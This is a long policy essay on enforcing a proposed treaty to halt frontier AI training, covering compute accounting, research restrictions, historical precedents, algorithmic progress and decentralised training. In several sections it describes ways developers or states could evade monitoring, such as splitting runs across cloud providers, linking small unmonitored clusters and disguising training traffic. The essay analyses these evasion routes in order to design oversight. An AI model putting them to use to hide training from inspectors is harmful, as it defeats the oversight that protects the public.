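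Such training spends most of its running time generating rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large run that used about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. Of these chips, 8,576 (82 per cent) ran inference and only 1,920 updated the weights.

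An inspector who classed those 8,576 chips as "inference" would describe their computation correctly but miss that it was part of training. Whether that computation counts as training also affects how a FLOP limit applies. Even if each chip ran at only 5 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the run would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the treaty's ceiling for post-training. A rule that counted only the weight updates would leave out four-fifths of the hardware.

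The detection tests may not work as well on runs like this. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their test jobs, and neither do Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson and colleagues looked for chips working in step, and gave the main training run 90 per cent of their simulated site's AI workload. Beam's chips did not all work in step, and only 18 per cent of them were updating weights.

The timing of requests and the movement of model weights can also provide clues. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that customers send requests at any time to a model that rarely changes, whereas a trainer sends batches of tasks to a model that changes repeatedly. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that generation and weight updates often run on separate systems. A regular flow of new weights from a small group of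 chips to a larger one would therefore be a good sign of reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need network data or the operator's records to see this flow, and both reveal more than a power meter does.

Telling training from inference would also stop being enough if someone trained a model that was dangerous to use. Barnett would allow inference on existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If a more dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to check which models the chips were running or how people were using those models. Those checks would be far more intrusive than looking for training, and would extend to clusters of only a few chips.

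### What a shutdown would interrupt

The share of computing that serves customers varies widely between companies. It was more than half in the older estimates for Google and Amazon, but it can be less than half at a company focused on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference. There is no current figure for the whole world.

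A general shutdown would affect a very large number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, counted about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. They sent 18 billion messages a week, so a one-day shutdown at that level of use would have blocked about 2.6 billion messages. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of European Union firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, though not all of it runs in large data centres. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers could move to another company's models, but a general shutdown would remove that option.

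The inspectors' response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If Kimpson and colleagues' stricter test worked as well in practice as in simulation, it would falsely flag about one in every thousand honest sites monitored. Sending inspectors to that site would do little harm, but cutting its power immediately could interrupt thousands of businesses.

The treaty allows people to keep using existing AI, but only on chips that inspectors can verify, and the technical methods can't yet give that assurance against a determined government. Applied strictly today, the treaty's power-off rule could therefore shut down much of the inference the treaty is meant to protect. Operators could reduce that risk by keeping the chips that serve customers in separate buildings from those used for training, with no fast link between them. Inspectors who had doubts about a training site could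 then have it switched off without interrupting service to customers.

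## Restricting AI research itself

Even if inspectors enforced a compute limit perfectly, AI could keep improving, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of the allowed compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours on full H100s and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but Meta's is eleven times as large, so DeepSeek's could be much too low and still support the argument.

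Scher and colleagues therefore want their treaty to restrict research as well as training. If methods kept improving at their recent rate, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, equal to nearly two years of progress. Someone might also find an alternative to neural networks that needs far less compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

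### What the law would have to define

The treaty draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect. This includes work on training methods that significantly improve general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the computing they need, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. The draft expressly allows work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis. An office in the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. The office could also propose changing the boundary between them as the field changed.

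"Significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds, and researchers often learn how much a method helps only after developing it. Many useful methods would also fall near the line between permitted and restricted research.

FlashAttention, published in 2022, is a faster way of computing attention, the step in which a language model works out which earlier words matter for the next one. It does the same calculation as before but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. It would therefore not help a developer stay under a FLOP limit, but it would let a small hidden cluster reach that limit sooner. A developer could argue that it saves no "computational resources", and a regulator could reply that chip-hours are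 a resource too. FlashAttention also makes permitted chatbots cheaper to run.

Better compilers raise a similar problem. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and a good one wastes less of the chip's time. If a new compiler raised utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, the same chips would do a quarter more work, much as if the owner had bought faster ones. The treaty draft restricts chip design but does not mention compilers. Adding them would affect much ordinary software engineering, including tools for weather models and other scientific work. There is a good case for leaving them out, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so even a perfect compiler could speed up a run that starts at 40 per cent by a factor of only 2.5.

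The hardest case is a safety technique that also makes models more capable, such as constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make its models less harmful. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the results. Gundlach and colleagues list constitutional AI among methods that make a model more useful without making its original training more efficient. A laboratory could call almost anything safety research if the law were based on a researcher's purpose, but a law based only on effects could stop the alignment research that Scher and colleagues want to see succeed before the halt ends. The "controlled" category is probably the best place for such work, but safety researchers would then need officials' continuing consent.

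### How much compute a discovery takes

Inspectors could spot forbidden research more easily if it needed a lot of computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them, and estimated how much computing each paper's experiments used. Limiting everyone to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit on total computing equal to GPT-2's training run.

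The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The FlashAttention experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a week's work at 40 per cent utilisation on hardware about as fast as 2.5 H100s. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP. Like FlashAttention, many of the nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could show that the answers were right without training a whole model. A new compiler would probably be similar. But some methods need many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's training among the memories of many chips, took hardware as fast as 50 H100s.

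Small-scale research would be hard to detect. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s can match GPT-2's training compute in under four days. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports knowing of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even eight H100s.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, closed models and post-training, so the research used more compute in total, but researchers working under a cap would be more careful with theirs. Among methods that needed a measurable amount of FLOP, total compute has risen about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical new method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. For now, Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

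Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful about caps because they find that most of the benefit of new methods appears only in large runs. An earlier study estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gains came from, the team removed modern components from a small language model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the components they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

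Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM, and this gain grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and combined three gains:

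352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. But if the result is roughly right, a compute limit also restricts how much anyone can gain from a new method.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this idea to an extreme in a simple model. Capability is the quality of the methods, A, multiplied by the training compute, T, until A reaches T. Beyond that point, capability stays at T². If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising A further has no effect. The paper also offers a less reassuring explanation of the Gundlach result. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because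 companies kept giving them larger runs. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, researchers would look for methods that suit small runs, as Barnett also expects.

Together, the two studies suggest that a small team could invent a method without inspectors noticing. But the team would need a large cluster to learn whether the method works at frontier scale and to get most of its benefit, and inspectors can watch large clusters.

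### How many people a ban would cover

Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups that a ban might cover.

| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | An Amazon research head said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
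| People at leading AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Total staff of ten companies, most of whom do no relevant research |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | Course enrolments, users of AI websites and the world's 47 million professional software developers |

Scher considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall figure. The number depends heavily on the definition of restricted research. A ban on better chips would add people at the hardware companies, and a ban on compilers would add many ordinary programmers.

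If an inspector can hold two interviews a day for 220 days a year, interviewing everyone once a year would take 11 or 12 inspectors for the leading companies' technical staff, about 160 for the conference-goers and more than 100,000 for all professional software developers. A narrow ban is therefore much easier to check. A government would also find it hard to recruit well-known researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But *The Closing Window* warns that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that states might not let inspectors into their classified programmes.

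### Checking on researchers and their code

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. Eight target covert projects, and twelve target organisations that have declared themselves because their permitted work is close to the restricted kind. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Some of the measures are weak, such as polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

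Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against covert projects. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, although AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme.

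At a declared company, an AI system could read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had shown the system everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scher would also station auditors at some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

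The most useful check on declared chips is to review training code for new methods. A secret team that discovered a method using a few chips would want to use it on a much larger cluster. If inspectors at that cluster found an unfamiliar training method, they would have evidence of forbidden research even without knowing who did it. The check fails if the team has a large cluster of its own, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

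The treaty draft would require a country to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a surprise inspection that another member demands, though no member has ever demanded one.

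Many researchers would stop simply because the work had become illegal, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative and it depends heavily on whether people expect enforcement. If staff fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 people at leading companies would remain, about as many as some insiders consider critical. But they would have to work in hiding and with little compute.

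Governments could also pay AI researchers to stop. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, to give them less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, so a similar programme would cost much more per person.

### When AI systems do the research

Most of these checks depend on a secret project needing scarce human experts. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially speed up AI research. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a large share of that research, perhaps all, by the time any agreement came into force.

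Inspectors would then learn little from interviews and employment records. They would have to search people's exchanges with AI systems for forbidden research. AI companies already scan their traffic for some dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, so adding AI research to the list would be easy. Proving to a rival government that the scan covered everything would be much harder. Users can disguise their requests, and a model needs so few chips to run that inspectors would have to cover nearly all chips.

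Governments could instead allow chips to run only approved models, but they would have to know which models were incapable of such research. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and a model trained on so little code would probably be worse at programming, one of the main things people use AI for. The rule would also come too late for capable models whose weights are already public.

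Automated researchers might still need large experiments to make progress. If capability stops at T² when compute is fixed, as in the simple model above, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could not raise it further. Experts disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research, and the public evidence does not settle the question. For enforcement, reading an AI system's work raises fewer legal objections than following a person.

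### Four earlier attempts to control research

Governments have restricted research before, with definitions that ranged from a list of subjects to anything that revealed how a bomb works.

| | What it covered | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law No. 25, occupied Germany, 1946 | Applied research on listed subjects | Bans, permits and reports, backed by prison or death | Institutes complied on paper; some controls lasted until 1955 |
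| *The Progressive* case, United States, 1979 | Information on nuclear weapons design, whatever its source | Court order against a magazine | Held for six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere |
| US controls on cryptography, to 2000 | Encryption software and technical data that might reach foreigners | Export licences and criminal penalties | Software spread anyway; the government relaxed the rules |
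| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 | Work likely to make certain viruses more dangerous | Withheld federal money | Some projects stopped, others got exceptions; case-by-case review followed |

The German law is the closest to a general licensing system for research. The Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed Germany, issued *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* on April 29, 1946. It banned applied research on military matters and on a list of subjects that included nuclear physics and aerodynamics. It required written permission from the zone commander for research on a second list of subjects. Institutes could do fundamental research on the banned subjects after notifying the commander in writing. They also had to report regularly, and one report a year had to be in language "as non-technical" as possible. The worst offences carried the death penalty.

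The CIA's *Research Establishments* records that German institutes in the American zone applied for permission and filed reports between 1946 and 1948. This shows that the permit and reporting system functioned, though some institutes may still have cheated. When West Germany formed a government in 1949, the occupiers kept their powers over research related to disarmament, according to the Federal Register (1949). West Germany could build its first nuclear reactors only after regaining most of its sovereignty in 1955. Some experts left the country. The aircraft designer Kurt Tank, for example, took a team to Argentina and built a jet fighter there.

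Few governments could enforce such a law without an occupying army. Its definition of banned research would also work less well for AI. Law No. 25 allowed physicists to study the nucleus but not to build a reactor, and those two activities are easy to tell apart. In AI, the code that demonstrates a new training method is usually the same code a developer would use.

*The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information on weapons design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. A federal judge blocked the article in March 1979. That September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter with much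 of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that other judges can consider the decision but need not follow it, because no higher court ruled. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress an idea that several people can reach independently, and far more people can test an idea in AI than one about hydrogen bombs.

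Besides secrecy orders on patents, cryptographers faced a broader restriction, because the government treated most strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, and officials told him that he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court ruled again. *Bernstein* is therefore weaker support for a right to publish AI code than people often claim. By the time the government relaxed the rules, encryption software had spread well beyond American control. Phil Zimmermann's program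 PGP had reached the internet in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Scher notes that this was a pause in government funding, although people often call it a ban on gain-of-function research. Officials asked other laboratories to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, said the pause had halted 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing proposals one at a time.

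A funding pause avoids most constitutional problems because a government can choose what to pay for. It worked on virologists because many depended on federal grants. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so cutting public funds would mainly affect universities, which can rarely afford a frontier training run.

### Civil liberties

The treaty draft asks governments to prohibit people from conducting, funding, teaching, publishing or supervising certain AI research, or helping others to collaborate on it. Governments would interview researchers who had broken no law and keep track of where they worked. Officials could later change which subjects were prohibited. A government could use those powers to silence a critic in the field or protect a favoured company from a competitor's ideas. Scher himself warns that bad actors could use some of his 28 mechanisms for political repression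 or to suppress legitimate research.

In the United States, bans on teaching and publishing would be the hardest to defend in court because stopping a lecture or a paper in advance restricts speech directly, unlike a limit on training runs. *The Progressive* shows that a judge may block publication of information about hydrogen bombs. A paper on faster training is much less directly connected to any particular harm, so the government would struggle to show that publishing it would cause a disaster.

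Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, control exports of technical knowledge and conduct extensive surveillance. They propose limiting abuse by defining the powers narrowly, making their use more transparent and sharing control among countries. Precedent is a weak defence, since the law on nuclear secrets is constitutionally doubtful and people object to existing surveillance too. Their better argument is that without research limits, inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers, which would intrude on far more people than watching tens of thousands of specialists.

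That argument is strongest for measures that leave most researchers alone, such as rewards for whistleblowers and reviews of new methods on large clusters. It is weaker for bans on teaching and publishing, which would restrict freedom the most and do little once a method had appeared abroad. But a government that gave up those bans would have to accept that small teams could keep inventing methods.

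## Smaller and scattered training runs

If small teams keep inventing more efficient training methods, developers will need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and a fixed compute limit will stop fewer dangerous runs. Developers have also learned to train one model on chips at several separate sites, which makes a large run harder to find. Nobody knows how fast either change will happen, but published estimates give a rough idea of how long a limit would stay effective.

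### Three times a year, or sixty

The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett collected comes from studies that measured different things. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated how much less data and how many fewer parameters later models needed to predict text equally well. The compute required halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two similar figures, a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of open models.

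The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from MIRI, the institute where the treaty's authors work. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and measures how quickly other developers catch up. After one model reaches a given score on a set of ten benchmarks, later models match that score with less compute. The paper fits a line to the decline in compute at each of about a dozen score levels. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

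At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year, because it holds the data and the model's size fixed. That figure leaves out better training data, which may account for much of the gain. If so, a ban on research into training methods would miss a large part of the problem.

Ho returned to the question in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Together, the error ranges of the estimates he reviewed span 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over a long period. Ho also criticises his own earlier work for assuming that all laboratories use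 equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what he estimated.

These differences matter a great deal after a few years, because the gains multiply:

compute needed after three years = 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (yearly factor)³

The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take at 40 per cent utilisation, since that is the largest cluster the treaty draft leaves unmonitored. Today they would need about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

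| Yearly factor | Basis | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 years |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, without post-training | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 22 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for all training | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 hours |

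The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies that by the end of 2029 someone could match a model trained with half of GPT-4's compute, using about as much compute as the Transformer's inventors used in 2017. That is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on fewer than 8 billion tokens.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress. Developers often distill later models from the answers of earlier ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, so under a halt, small models could catch up with the best existing model this way, and then the gains would run out.

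The fitted lines are also unstable. The yearly factor ranges from about 9 to 30,000 across the score levels given any weight in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and the highest comes from only seven months of releases. Critics commenting on the post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that newer models do more of their computing during use. Leaving out two models that critics thought unusually inefficient lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The post forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

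A compute limit might slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, although many others did not. A government choosing a limit should probably plan for about 10 a year and check that figure often.

### Why training used to need one building

During training, each chip works on its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their corrections so that they all continue from the same weights. The newsletter Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they have to do this constantly, so developers traditionally put them in one data centre with very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with home internet connections instead, each exchange of corrections for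 a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Newer methods let each site work alone for much longer and then send a compressed summary of its changes. In experiments, exchanging updates less often cut traffic by a factor of up to 500, even without compression, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. With eight sites, a developer needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

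Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods that policymakers often confuse. They call it distributed training when a large company spreads a run over its own data centres, and decentralised training when many people pool their chips over the internet with nobody in charge.

Companies have begun to spread training runs across multiple sites. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, and NVIDIA has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network, with 23 sites across the eastern United States joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

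Satellites could detect every site in such a network, because the smallest would use 300 megawatts and satellites can reliably recognise a data centre at 10. But a company could use the network to get around a badly written rule. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s, and a company could link ten clusters just below that limit. The treaty draft prevents this by counting all chips that work on one job as one cluster.

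Such a definition is harder to apply when the developer rents computing power. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. (The name comes from splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities.) No single company would see the whole run, so the companies would have to share information about their customers to catch it. Customers would reasonably dislike this, and Kryś and colleagues find that work on such information-sharing schemes is moving too slowly.

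### Volunteers on the internet

The largest training run over ordinary internet links by March 2026 produced a model with 72 billion parameters, according to *Covenant-72B* (2026). Anybody could contribute chips to the run. The model scored close to centrally trained models of similar scale, although those used different data and methods. Training a model of that size takes roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training.

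*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that July, on weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Each unit of computing power yielded 63 per cent as much training as it would have in a cluster of H100s. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which 19 H100s in one room could have done in the same time.

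These runs use far less compute than frontier runs. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4, the largest run known in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 800 times the estimate for the 72-billion-parameter model. If frontier runs kept growing at their recent pace after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest in March 2026 used more than 2,000 times as much compute as that model.

Epoch AI finds that decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts the trends will hold, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network could do 3 × 10²⁷, but Bitcoin pays its participants.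 Epoch AI concludes that the techniques would probably work at frontier scale, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to reach that scale this decade.

That is reassuring for a licensing system with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but much less so for a ban at 10²⁴, which volunteers could break without reaching the frontier. In December 2025 the network behind the 72-billion-parameter model was doing about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. At that speed it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days and 10²⁵ in a little over four months. Epoch AI concludes more generally that where enforcement depends on large data centres, a regulator cannot control models small enough for decentralised projects to train.

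Stopping these projects is a different problem. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network with no central server may have no operator to prosecute and no single point to shut down, since it can reorganise itself when chips drop out. In mid-2025, however, they found that no training network was yet fully decentralised. A public project also has to attract strangers, so investigators can join it like anyone else, and a ban would frighten away many contributors.

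A group of small clusters secretly training one model together would be more worrying. At the efficiency loss Epoch AI assumes, a hundred clusters of 16 H100s would need about 2.5 times as much compute as a single site, but would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks. One such cluster alone would take five years. The treaty draft forbids such joint training, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit any of the hundred clusters. A government could easily afford the chips, though their price of around $50 million would be a lot for a criminal.

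Ansari cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require control of nearly all computing infrastructure. Ansari thinks inspectors could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to keep working, because scattering a run does not reduce the compute it needs and large companies can adopt any useful technique themselves. Their argument is stronger for frontier models. Mueller's objection applies mainly to low compute limits, for which small clusters matter.

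### More ability without a new large run

A model can also become more capable after its main training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. A regulator who judged models by total training compute would have scrutinized GPT-4.5 more closely than GPT-5.

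Long reasoning uses compute each time a model answers a question. Barnett therefore suggests that if a dangerous level of ability required a lot of inference, only large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters, though for training rather than customer use.

Openly released weights cause more lasting problems. In September 2026 Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on donated chips that the organisation calls the largest ever carried out in public view. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, so the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would ban a run of this size, but it falls below the EU threshold, which is four times higher, and the American ones, which are 40 times higher.

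At two bytes per parameter, the finished weights are a little over a terabyte and fit in the memory of 14 H100s. Once the weights are public, the owner of a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored could run the model. Barnett adds that even if everyone who had a dangerous model deleted it, governments might be unable to prove this to one another.

After a model's release, a government could still restrict its large-scale use, because serving it to many people takes specialised chips that few can afford, as Kryś and colleagues note. The government could do little about a small group using one copy, or about people who improve the model. Post-training suits scattered chips particularly well, because participants can generate the model's practice attempts separately. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of chips to do this for an open model with 32 billion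 parameters. The result seems to have been slightly worse than the original model, for reasons that remain unclear, so the danger still depends mostly on what future attempts achieve.

### What it costs to keep a limit useful

A government can lower the limit as methods improve. If they improve by a factor of 3 a year, a ban that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to drop to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If they improve by a factor of 10 a year, it has to drop to 10²², which a university department could reach with 16 H100s in less than three weeks. Lowering the limit would make enforcement more expensive, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn. Monitoring smaller clusters would also help against scattered runs, but a rule that covered clusters of more than four H100s would apply to anyone with about $150,000 worth of chips.

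Barnett also mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the most common form of distributed training, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so sites with little memory can't help to train a large one. People also use that memory to run large open models privately, so a strict cap would push them towards cloud companies. The cap may also not work for long. In the run described in *Agora*, each volunteer held only part of the model, so nobody needed enough memory for the whole. So far that has worked with a fairly small model.

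Internet providers could look for the traffic from scattered training, but there may be little of it. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained across continents in 2024, exchanged data for about 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of work. At one byte per parameter, that averages about 30 megabits per second for a site, and an office could easily use as much to back up files. Barnett thinks competent adversaries could disguise the pattern. Providers would have to monitor everyone's connections to catch the less competent ones, so this is probably the worst trade-off of the four. Intelligence agencies watching a few suspects would intrude on fewer people. The treaty draft's restrictions on research into scattered training would come late, because several working methods are already public.

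Revising the threshold periodically costs the least money, and the EU act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a limit that officials review annually will be ten times too high just before each review, while quarterly reviews would keep the error below a factor of two. But frequent changes make it risky to plan a run that takes months, and officials would have to choose each new number from estimates as uncertain as those above. They would also face pressure in both directions, because a licensing threshold like Belfield's is meant to rise over time, while the threshold for a ban meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall. Lowering the limit also does not affect models that developers trained lawfully under the old one.

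There is also a limit to how far a compute threshold can usefully be lowered. One H100 running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, a training run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need no more than that in about six years. At a factor of 10 it would take three years, and at 60 less than two. Barnett writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

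## When other countries do not join

A government that halts training imposes losses on its own country, but how much safety it gains depends on what other governments do. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 4 to 14 months over that period. If the United States alone halted training for a year, Chinese laboratories that kept up their pace would probably take the lead before the year ended.

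### The racing objection

A partial halt stops the careful developers and leaves the most dangerous work to the careless ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, raises this objection to its own proposal and describes how the damage could spread. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. A member state could secretly move forbidden research to a country that inspectors can't enter. A government that thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it might try, and others might then abandon the agreement and race too. Suspicion of cheating is enough to start such a race, and governments that foresee this may never sign.

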